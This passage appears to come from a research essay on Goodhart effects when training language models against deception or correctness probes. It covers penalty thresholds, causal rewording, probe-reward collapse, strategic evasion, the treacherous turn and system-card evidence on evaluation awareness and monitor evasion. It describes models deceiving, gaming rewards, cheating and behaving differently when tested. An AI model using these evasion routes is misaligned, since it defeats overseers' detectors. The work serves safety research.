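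The quadratic example gives the same curve. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy's score grew roughly in proportion to d. If U = kd, then V = U − 0.1U² becomes V = d(k − 0.1k²d), which is their best-of-n formula with α = k and β = 0.1k². One neglected quadratic term would therefore be enough to produce their curve, but this doesn't show that such a term caused their proxies to fail.

Larger proxies led to higher scores on the goal. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its goal score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's, so it did not over-optimise faster. These proxies scored text and stayed fixed while the policy trained. A probe on the policy's own activations can also fail because training changes how the policy represents what the probe detects, so its curve might turn down sooner.

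### Limiting how far optimisation goes

The curves suggest stopping training early. A developer can label a sample of the policy's answers at intervals and stop once the answers are no longer becoming more honest. The detector's score can't show when to stop, because it may keep rising after honesty peaks. The labels also need to be reliable on the new answers, which is difficult if the developer chose a detector because honesty is hard to judge from text.

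A KL penalty seems to work much like early stopping. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the goal's score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance without improving the goal's score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

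Laidlaw's later paper, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, recommends measuring distance from a reference policy with the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. The improvement in true reward is at least the improvement in the proxy minus a term that grows as the policy leaves the reference policy's distribution. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over answers from the reference policy π₀. In tests in five environments, penalties based on this idea worked better than KL penalties.

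The policy that exploited heavy-tailed errors by writing a one-in-a-billion answer once in a thousand times had a KL divergence of only about 0.014 but a chi-squared divergence of about 0.001²/10⁻⁹ = 1,000. If the detector's errors have standard deviation σX under the original model, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average error by at most σX√χ². In this example, σX² is 0.75, so raising the average error by 1 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.3.

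Quantilization limits selection more directly. The developer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the original model's answers instead of taking the highest-scoring one, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose the detector badly misjudges one answer in 100,000. With q = 0.01, at most one chosen answer in 1,000 is misjudged this badly, however high such answers score. To approximate this, a developer could draw 1,000 answers and choose at random among the ten highest-scoring. Always taking the highest-scoring of the 1,000 could make these misjudged answers almost 1,000 times as common, or about one choice in 100.

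Refitting instead updates the detector as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and refitted probes in training that penalised activations associated with harmful answers. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still often complied with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell substantially when the probes were refitted after every update. New probes fitted after training had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 measured on the original models.

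Each refit ran the same labelled answers through the current model, so it could correct for changes in how the model encoded those answers, but it added no labels for new kinds of text. The trained models did produce such text. They almost never refused outright, and many of their responses to harmful requests were garbled, particularly in one of the two models tested. Covering these responses would require labelling the model's current answers throughout training, and regular refitting may carry its own risks.

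## Causal effects: lowering the score without changing the behaviour

A causal effect occurs when training changes something that affects the detector's score but not the behaviour. For example, training might remove a few cautious phrases from a deceptive answer, lowering its score without changing its content. This can happen even when the answer is ordinary and its activations closely resemble those the probe was fitted on.

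### A causal graph for the deception probe

Suppose that a model's intent to mislead has three consequences. It makes the answer false, it leaves a trace in the activations that raises the probe's score, and it makes the wording more hedged, with phrases like "as far as I know". Hedged wording also raises the score, whatever caused it:

intent → false answer

intent → score

intent → hedged wording → score

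topic → hedged wording

The wording of an answer doesn't affect whether it is true, so changing the wording can change the score without changing the answer's truth. For example, suppose the score is 2·(deceptive) + 1·(hedged), where each term in brackets is 1 or 0.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three interventions that produce causal effects, and all three fit on this graph. The first acts on a shared cause, which here is intent. If training removes the intent to mislead, false answers and scores both fall, as the developer wanted. The score then becomes less informative, because the remaining differences in score come mostly from wording.

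The second kind of intervention acts on an intermediary between the goal and the metric. Hedging is one such intermediary, because deception affects the score partly through hedging. If training removes hedging from every answer, the score of a hedged lie drops from 3 to 2, but the answer is still a lie.

The third, metric manipulation, sets the score directly. One crude way is to edit the probe's constant b. Training through the probe can have the same effect if one layer subtracts a fixed vector from every activation and a later layer adds it back. The product w·h then falls by a constant, and the model's output stays the same.

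Garrabrant proposed a test that separates causal effects from the other three. A causal effect goes away if one samples cases that already have a good score, instead of intervening to give cases a good score. Take 1,000 answers from an untrained model:

| | Hedged | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 180 (score 3) | 20 (score 2) |
| Honest | 160 (score 1) | 640 (score 0) |

Suppose the developer flags scores above 2, which catches 90 percent of the lies and no honest answers. Of the 820 answers that pass, 20 (2.4 percent) are deceptive. Now suppose training makes all the wording plain and changes nothing else. All 1,000 answers then pass, and 20 percent of them are deceptive.

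Both before and after training, every lie scores at least 2 and every honest answer at most 1, so a threshold of 1.5 would have caught every lie and the AUROC is 1. A causal effect can therefore make a penalty or a badly placed threshold fail even though the detector still ranks every lie above every honest answer.

Wording does much less damage if the developer only selects among answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call a factor like wording an ignored additional cause. Under selection, it adds noise, or causes extremal effects if its distribution is unusual.

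### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that a lie earns a reward of 3, an honest answer earns 0, and the developer subtracts λ times the detector's score. The total rewards are then:

| Answer | Formula | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged lie | 3 − 3λ | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Plain lie | 3 − 2λ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Hedged truth | −λ | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Plain truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

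At λ = 1, the best policy is to lie in plain words. Any smaller positive λ also removes the hedging and keeps the lies. Honesty becomes the best policy only when λ exceeds 1.5, where 3 − 2λ falls below 0. More generally, if lying earns g and the probe puts weight a on deception itself, λ must exceed g/a. The weight on hedging doesn't appear in this threshold because the policy can stop hedging without losing any reward.

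Probes that look the same on ordinary answers can therefore need very different penalties. Each of these probes gives 3 to a hedged lie and 0 to a plain truth:

| Weight on deception | Weight on hedging | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | no value is enough |

If the validation set contains only hedged lies and plain truths, all five have an AUROC of 1.

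Rewording a lie may reduce its reward, though. If plain wording made a lie less convincing and cut its reward from 3 to 2, a plain lie would earn 2 − 2λ, and with the original weights any penalty above 1 would be enough.

A very large penalty isn't safe either, because it also punishes honest hedging. Suppose the honest answer to some questions is uncertain, and saying so earns 2. With a weight of 1 on hedging, this useful hedging survives as long as the penalty λ is below 2, so penalties between 1.5 and 2 remove the lies and keep the hedging. With weights of 1 on deception and 2 on hedging, removing all the lies takes a penalty above 3, but the useful hedging disappears at 1, so no single penalty can remove all the lies and keep the hedging.

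### Why a probe puts weight on wording

In the toy case, deception alone separates the answers perfectly, but a fitted probe may still use hedging. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen with probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Such a probe will use a correlated feature whenever that feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary.

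Suppose the nearest deceptive example lies at 2 on an intent axis and 1 on a hedging axis, the nearest honest one lies at −2 and −1, and the rest are too far away to matter. A boundary based on intent alone has a margin of 2. A probe direction of (2, 1) raises the margin to √5, or about 2.24, so a maximum-margin fit gives hedging half as much weight as intent. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same solution on separable data if it runs long enough. Probe data are often separable, because an activation has thousands of entries and the fitting set may contain only hundreds of examples.

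Better data can remove this weight. If the fitting set also had plain lies at (2, −1) and hedged truths at (−2, 1), the widest-margin probe would again use intent alone. Similar examples can expose a bad probe after fitting. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) tested probes for a noun's gender or number on sentences altered to change that property. The probes had been nearly perfect on the original nouns, but their accuracy fell in every setting.

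*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides some direct evidence that wording moves a linear score. It studied reward models, whose final step is much like a probe. Adding a "hedging" direction to the activations of the reward model Skywork raised its reward by about 0.71 per unit. But adding a "confidence" direction raised it by 0.77, so the two directions probably share something other than hedging or confidence. In the reward model ArmoRM, the hedging effect was less than a hundredth as large, although ArmoRM's rewards are also on a much smaller scale.

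### Two routes from the score to the weights

A developer can train on the score by differentiating through the probe or by using the score as a reward. The two methods put different kinds of pressure on the model.

With a penalty λp in the loss, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the model's weights θ, for a fixed text:

∇θ(λp) = λ · p(1 − p) · (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ w

The last factor is the probe's direction w, and the factor before it converts a desired change in the activation h into changes in the weights. The expression has no term for the model's output. If a small weight change can lower w·h without affecting the output, the gradient favours it as much as any other change with the same effect on the score. Wehner and Fritz trained through toxicity probes in this way.

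Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward over answers that the policy writes:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y)

Both factors can depend on θ, because R may include a probe score computed from the policy's own activations. The product rule gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y)

Since ∇π = π∇log π, the first sum is the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over sampled answers. A standard policy gradient estimates this sum, and the resulting update makes each sampled answer more or less likely according to its reward. It omits the second sum, which contains the gradient through the probe. With frozen-model scoring, the second sum is zero, so omitting it doesn't change the gradient.

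The policy gradient therefore compares texts, and doesn't measure how encoding the same text differently could improve its score. Encodings can still change as a by-product, because the weights that make a text more likely also produce the activations. Text can also influence later activations, so if a probe scores the last token of an answer, earlier phrases can change the score.

Policy gradients also favour rewording early in training, even when the penalty is large enough that honesty earns the most reward. Suppose a model initially tells hedged lies 70 percent of the time, plain lies 25 percent, hedged truths 2 percent and plain truths 3 percent, and λ = 2. The average reward is −2.39. In the simplest version of the method, with one adjustable number for each kind of answer, the update is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The update is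 0.25 × 1.39 ≈ 0.35 for plain lies and 0.03 × 2.39 ≈ 0.07 for plain truths, so it is almost five times larger for plain lies, although plain truths earn more. A developer who stopped training at this stage would find lower scores and mostly reworded lies, whereas with more training the model would become honest.

### Whether pushing along the probe's direction changes behaviour

Training through a probe would work well if the model used the probe's direction to decide what to say, but a high AUROC doesn't show that it does. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers fit the probe after the model has finished training, so its accuracy shows what information the activations contain but not whether the model uses it. The review describes conflicting results from interventions on activations. One group used a probe's gradient to change the activations and improved a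 language model's performance on sentences chosen to test subject-verb agreement. Another removed properties such as parts of speech and found that performance didn't necessarily fall much, even when a probe had predicted the property accurately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to suggest hypotheses, and then test those hypotheses with interventions.

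Even the best possible probe may give a poor direction for changing the model. Suppose deception raises the first of two activation entries by 1 and leaves the second alone, while the topic moves both together. If each entry has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best linear probe has weights proportional to 1 and −0.9. The second entry carries no information about deception by itself, but the probe subtracts it to cancel out the topic. A gradient step against the probe's weights changes both entries, and 45 percent of the fall in the score comes from the second.

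*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the general formula for the ideal probe direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance within them. This direction is usually different from Δμ itself.

They compared these directions on three instruction-tuned models by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. For a fair comparison, they chose strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. The best probe directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, however, steering along the best probe direction had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. Although these probes were computed from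 a formula rather than trained, the results suggest that pushing activations along w is often inefficient but rarely has no useful effect.

One remedy would be to fit probes only in directions that affect the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that the outputs of four language models were sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1 percent of the available dimensions, and that these directions varied with the context. Restricting probes to them improved steering by 17 to 118 percent and reduced detection accuracy by 3 percent. Training against such a probe might be less able to lower the score without changing the output. But the output could still change in the wrong way, for instance by losing its hedges. Shafran and Geva also didn't use these probes as training targets.

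Updating the probe during training doesn't guarantee success either. Kumar and colleagues analyse a profession classifier trained against a continually updated gender probe. In their example, the probe's accuracy can fall to 50 percent, no better than guessing, while the classifier still uses gender.

### Whether reinforcement learning selects or intervenes

Garrabrant's test relies on a distinction between sampling and intervening, and reinforcement learning has features of both. It changes the model's weights, which sounds like an intervention. But if a frozen model does the scoring, every text keeps its score, and training only changes how often the policy writes it. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is the original one with its probabilities reweighted:

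π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Plain lies make up 2 percent of the 1,000 original answers in the table above. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, they get a reward of 1, so their weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they become 99.8 percent of the ideal policy's answers. Selection can produce nearly the same result. If the developer drew 200 answers from the untrained model and kept one with the highest total reward, that answer would be a plain lie 98 percent of the time.

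So in the toy case, the failure requires a reward for lying that competes with the detector, but it doesn't strictly require an intervention. Selecting on the detector's score alone would give honest, plain answers, but selecting on the total reward gives plain lies. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the second outcome would count as selection with an ignored additional cause, not as a causal effect.

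The training is still arguably causal, because it changed the process that linked deception to the score. The original model hedged 90 percent of its lies, and the trained one hedges almost none, even when it is later run without selection. Training can also change answers to prompts that the detector never scored.

Knowing what training could have changed matters more than which Goodhart label applies. If the scorer is frozen, only the text can have changed, and the damage resembles that of heavy selection. If the scorer uses the policy's current weights, its encodings may have changed too, and selecting among the original model's answers can't reproduce that change.

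### A correctness probe used as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project report for Stanford's course CS 224R, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one probe both to select answers and to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target. A program called the verifier checks each equation exactly. The probe estimates whether the answer will be correct, so a high score is good here, and the risk is that training raises the score without making the answers more accurate.

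They first trained the model for 100 steps with the verifier as the reward. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations at the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before it answers. On 406 held-out problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, up from about 0.90 before this training.

Using the probe to select the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent, a gain of 12.1 points. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, the gain was 8.6 points.

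Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward and trained for another 100 steps. One run started from the model that had trained with the verifier, and another from the earlier model, which had only learned from worked examples:

| Starting model | Average probe score | Verifier score during training | Accuracy in a later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the verifier | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.32 | 55.0% to 23.6% |
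| Trained on examples only | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.17 | 29.0% to 7.3% |

The reported losses are 25 and 22 points, but the first figure comes from the training log and the second from the later test. On the test, the first loss was 31 points. In the first run, the probe and verifier scores stayed close for about 30 steps, then diverged. In the second, the verifier's score was already falling by step 20.

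These results amount to a version of Garrabrant's test, because they compare selecting high-scoring answers with training the model to produce them. When the system answered only if its best sample had a probe score of at least 0.98, it answered about a third of the problems and got 99.2 percent of them right. After training, the average score was 0.99, but most answers were wrong. The problems answered under the threshold were presumably easier, but this can't explain the gap. Even if all the first run's correct answers had come from the easiest third, its accuracy there would have been at most about 72 percent. Noise alone would not have pushed accuracy below its starting level, though the trained model's answers may also have been unlike those the probe was fitted on.

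Writing style seems to be the main cause. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of marker in the model's reasoning, such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. In the model trained with the verifier, 15 percent of answers had at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One answer aimed for 25 but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. This matches the causal graph, with orderly style in place of plain wording. However, Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't test whether adding or removing markers in a fixed answer changed the score, so something else that changed with the style may have raised it.

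The report describes the policy as having "gradient access" to the probe, but no gradient passed through the probe. The reward was a single number for each answer, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The copy that supplied the activations was replaced with the latest version of the policy each round, so this was not frozen-model scoring as defined earlier. The score could therefore have risen because the policy encoded text differently, because it wrote different text, or both. Scoring the final answers with the original model would have separated the two effects.

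### The evidence on steering

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training turned the probe's direction into one that controls the model's accuracy. Before using the probe as a reward, they steered the model along this direction on 97 partial answers and compared its accuracy with that under steering in a random direction. The differences were −7, +2 and −3 points at three steering strengths, and +4, +8 and −5 points after the first run with the probe as the reward. Steering along another direction that predicted correctness, but that the training hadn't optimised, gave differences between −2 and 0 points.

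The samples are too small to support this claim. The report gives no sample size for the repeated test, but if it was also 97, the difference of 8.3 points has a standard error of about 5.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is then about −3 to +20 points, and 8.3 was the largest of three differences. Yeung and Ramaswamy treat +8.3 as significant because it lies outside the earlier range of −7 to +2, but that range comes from only three noisy results, and another sample of the same size could easily fall outside it.

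Most of the gap between the probe's direction and the random direction also comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 23.7 percent without steering to 17.0 percent. Steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy only to 25.3 percent. This is weak evidence that the probe's direction improved accuracy, and a single unlucky choice of random direction could explain the gap. Detecting a true gap of this size four times out of five would take about 380 partial answers in each group.

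The first test has the same weakness, so it doesn't establish that the direction had no effect before training. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that steering the larger model Qwen2-7B along a correctness direction shifted its hallucination rate by 9.1 points. A test with 97 partial answers would detect an effect that large only about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the drop in accuracy under training is much stronger, because the drop was far larger than sampling error and appeared in both runs, although there was only one run from each starting point.

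### Variants that avoided the collapse

Two other designs used the probe in training without a loss of accuracy. In one, the reward was the verifier's score multiplied by the probe's. The verifier gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so its reward couldn't exceed that, whatever its style. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent after training with the verifier alone. In the other, the model made eight attempts at each problem, the probe picked four, and only those affected the weights. The verifier still supplied the reward, and accuracy was 59.8 percent. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't regard either gain as significant. The second design changed the model's style, halving the average number of answers it wrote per attempt from 1.83 to 0.91.

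Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for a third design but didn't run the comparison. Many policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from each reward to reduce noise. In this design, the baseline for an answer would be the probe's average score on the other answers to the same problem. This baseline doesn't depend on the answer itself, so on average it leaves the gradient unchanged, and training wouldn't reward the policy for raising the probe's score.

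Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less it influences the policy's gradient. But every design that avoided the collapse, or should avoid it in theory, also used an exact verifier, so their experiments can't rule out the simpler explanation that the verifier prevented it. The multiplied reward works because the verifier stops style from earning reward whenever an answer is wrong. A developer who turns to a deception probe because nobody can reliably check the answers has no such verifier. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, which might work without a verifier, but they didn't test it.

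## Adversarial effects: when something exploits the detector

An adversarial effect occurs when an agent uses the detector's score to advance its own goal. For a model in training, it isn't obvious what that agent would be.

### An agent with its own goal

In Garrabrant's definition, the agent's goal W competes with V for the same resources. An agent that knows someone is optimising U therefore has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. For example, if scouts look for tall basketball players, players have a reason to lie about their height.

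For the deception probe, suppose W is that users buy a particular product. The agent succeeds if the answers with the lowest deception scores promote the product.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the developer gives the agent an incentive. In adversarial misalignment the developer gives none. The agent applies its own selection, knowing that the developer will select on the score. Their model of this is named after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people base decisions on an indicator, the more others will corrupt it:

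developer's score = V + X

agent's metric = W · X

The error X is positive when an answer looks more honest than it is. The agent favours answers with a high W · X, where W and X are both positive or both negative.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers shopping questions. Half of its answers recommend the product, half use plain wording, and all are equally honest. The probe gives plain wording a better score. If wording and recommendation are unrelated, the best-scoring of 16 answers recommends the product half the time. Now suppose the model writes plainly whenever it recommends the product and hedges whenever it doesn't. It still recommends the product in half of its answers, and its average score is the same as before. But the best-scoring of 16 answers now recommends the product unless none of the 16 does, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening. The developer's selection therefore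 promotes the product, and the developer couldn't detect this by checking the averages.

The effect is also strong with continuous values. If V, W and X are independent and standard normal, the correlation between W and W · X is zero across all answers but about 0.93 among the top 1 percent by detector score.

Cobra effects begin with an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal. Reinforcement learning with a probe has the same form because it adds the probe's score to the task reward.

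In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes another cause of the score, one that was constant or unobserved when the developer studied the score. For instance, if none of the examples used to fit the probe ended with an offer to show sources, a policy might learn to lower its deception score by adding one.

In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only adds more selection on the score. Suppose a policy privately drafts 16 answers, predicts the probe's score for each exactly, and outputs the highest-scoring one. A developer who then picks the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is selecting from 256 drafts. With σV = 1 and σX = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the score's overstatement rises from 0.39 to about 0.63, but the chosen answer's average honesty also rises, from 1.58 to about 2.53. This kind of cobra effect can therefore be harmless until the selection reaches answers unlike the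 examples used to fit the probe.

### Three candidates for the adversary

If training lowers a model's deception scores and the model still deceives, it has evaded the detector. Evasion describes the outcome and leaves the cause open. At least three things could be responsible:

- A goal-free optimiser. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, and some of those changes lower the score without making the model more honest.
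- A policy with evasive habits. Training has taught the model to do things that lower the score, such as writing plainly, but the model doesn't represent the detector.
- A strategic policy. The model represents the fact that a detector is scoring it, and it acts to protect a goal.

An exploit's effect on detectors that played no part in training depends on what produced it. An optimiser that works through the probe's gradient pushes activations along one direction. If an unseen probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the trained one, and both are unit vectors, the push lowers the unseen probe's weighted sum by only 30 percent as much. The damage should therefore be limited to detectors that resemble the trained one. An evasive habit, such as plain wording, carries over through the text. It would lower the score of any detector that associates hedging with lies, even one that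 reads only the text, but it wouldn't affect a detector that checks answers against known facts. A strategic policy would act on its beliefs about which detectors are present, so it might behave honestly because of a detector that doesn't exist and lie in front of one it has no reason to suspect.

Switching the detector off should not by itself change the behaviour of a model shaped only by a goal-free optimiser or by evasive habits, because its weights stay the same. If training continues without the detector, habits that reduce the task reward should fade, but those that don't affect it may remain. A strategic policy could change its behaviour without further training, as soon as it inferred that it was no longer being scored.

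*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, connects this to the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and pursues its own goal afterwards. Testing is a weak defence, because such a system has a reason to wait until the tests are over. The paper gives the example of testing programs that should only ever print 1. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a long time and then print 0. The longest possible delay before the 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so in the worst case no practical amount of testing would be enough.

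The candidates also differ in how they depend on scale. A goal-free optimiser can fool a probe even in a tiny network, and it should do more damage with more training steps or a larger penalty. A model develops evasive habits only if it explores enough to stumble on them and receives enough reward to reinforce them. A strategic policy needs to know about detectors and plan around them, so experiments on small models might not reveal it. *Embedded Agency* predicts that as optimisation becomes more powerful, the four Goodhart effects will appear in roughly the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned that their over-optimisation curves might no longer hold once models became capable of such strategies.

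A model's evasive habits can look like a strategy. If developers score only prompts that look like tests, the model may learn to write plainly on those prompts and nowhere else. Its behaviour would then change when prompts stopped looking like tests, even though it had no plan. A better check for strategy would be to give the model a document describing a kind of detector it never encountered in training. If its answers then changed in a way that would fool that detector, habit would be an unlikely explanation.

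### Which of them meet the definition

The goal-free optimiser doesn't meet Garrabrant's definition, because it has no goal W. The task reward can favour lies, but it shouldn't count as W, because the developer wrote both that reward and the penalty, so the conflict is between two parts of the developer's own objective. If that were enough for an adversary, almost any training with two terms in its loss would have one. The failures fit better as causal if training leads the model to reword or re-encode the same lie, and as extremal if training pushes activations far from the examples used to fit the detector.

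Machine-learning researchers call inputs found by gradient descent "adversarial", but a human attacker usually supplies the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prefer the term "evasion attacks" and leave malicious players out of their formal results. Their theorems about heavy-tailed errors therefore don't cover a policy that chooses where the errors fall.

Evasive habits are closer to a cobra effect, because the developer has provided an incentive and something has exploited an ignored cause of the score. But in a cobra effect, the agent changes that cause in order to raise the metric. A policy with evasive habits writes plainly because training reinforced plain answers, much as a stick insect resembles a twig without knowing anything about birds. Evasive habits are therefore causal effects, produced by the training process.

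Only the strategic policy clearly qualifies. Its goal could be as ordinary and short-term as passing tests, if passing them sometimes conflicted with honesty. The goal could also arise without a developer intending it. *Embedded Agency* points out that a search through many possible policies may find one that is itself an optimiser, called a mesa-optimiser. Its goal may differ from the developer's, as long as it led to good results in training. If the mesa-optimiser becomes aware of the training process, it may perform well just so that training leaves it in place.

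The boundary between habits and strategy probably isn't sharp. A model might give certain answers because it has learned that graders generally favor them, even if it has learned nothing about probes and has no goal beyond the current task.

### Whether the category is too broad

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category covers too many different things, and that Garrabrant defines it in terms of agents while he defines regressional, extremal and perhaps causal effects in terms of statistics. Mixing definitions this way makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post largely drops the second objection because Goodhart's law may not fit any single formalism, but it still favors splitting up the adversarial category.

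It proposes separating rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place from rewards whose maximum is right but whose gradients lead the wrong way. The earlier example of hedged and plain lies had the first problem at λ = 1 and the second at λ = 2. Neither case involved an agent that knew about the probe, so this distinction seems to be about incentives in general.

The post also discusses whether executives who inflate reported earnings belong in the same category as an AI system that tampers with its own reward signal. In both cases, the party being judged supplies the evidence. A probe on the policy's current activations similarly relies on evidence from the policy it judges. A frozen model is more like an outside auditor, though it still depends on the text it receives.

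David Manheim replied in a comment on the post that every multi-agent failure is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. In other words, a failure can be adversarial because of who or what brings it about and also fall under one of the other labels, which describe how it happens. For example, when a strategic policy rewords its lies, the effect is both adversarial and causal.

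This seems to be the best defence of the category, though it means giving up the idea of four parallel types. The agent still matters because it affects which remedies will last. Scoring with a frozen model may solve most of the problem if the optimiser has no goals and rewording a lie is hard. A strategic policy would have a reason to look for another way to evade the detector, and might find one without further training.

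### What models know about tests and monitoring

A strategic policy has to recognize that it may be under observation, and there is now a lot of evidence that models often do. Much of it comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card has little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

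Models don't always mention such awareness in their text. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 notes this both for recognising tests and for reasoning about being graded. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a breakdown by conversational turn:

| Evidence of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
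| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Of the turns with clear evidence of awareness, 86 percent showed it only in the activations, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed most of them. The table also suggests that the activation method is unreliable. The model voiced awareness in 1.1 percent of turns, but the activations clearly confirmed it in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3 percent of all turns. Some of the 6.5 percent of turns with evidence only in the activations may also be false alarms.

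Some models also reason about training itself. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (Cam, 2026) cites a report from Apollo that GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions might affect its future behaviour through training. According to Cam, Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reinforces some behaviours over others. A policy would need this kind of knowledge to protect a goal during training, but having the knowledge doesn't show that a model has a goal to protect.

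Evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. A model with a strategic policy would change its behaviour immediately, without retraining, but so would a model that habitually behaves well on anything labelled a test, or one that took the line as a hint that cheating was forbidden. The test used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

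Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of test awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, suppressing that suspicion would make the model easier to misuse even if it had never behaved better because it thought it was being tested.

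Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. The models voiced awareness of a test in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones, yet they did worse in the test by 10 to 37 percentage points, which does not fit a simple story of models hiding bad behaviour. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. They seem to have been trying to satisfy the grader and often misjudged what it was measuring. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

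None of this shows a model deliberately lowering an activation probe's score. To do that, it would need to know or guess what the probe measures, have a reason to evade it, and be able to change its text or activations in the right way. The evidence is strongest for a general awareness of tests, which is the easiest of these. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. But a model can control its words more directly than its activations, so this skill may not carry over to activation probes. Models have learned to evade detectors in experiments, but the researchers created the incentive by rewarding the behaviour the detector flags.

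In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as limitations that these capabilities, and the models' awareness of tests, may be greater than it believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the later Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities, though Anthropic did not consider them strong enough to undermine the argument. These judgements concern hidden behaviour in general and do not establish how well a model could control a probe's readings.

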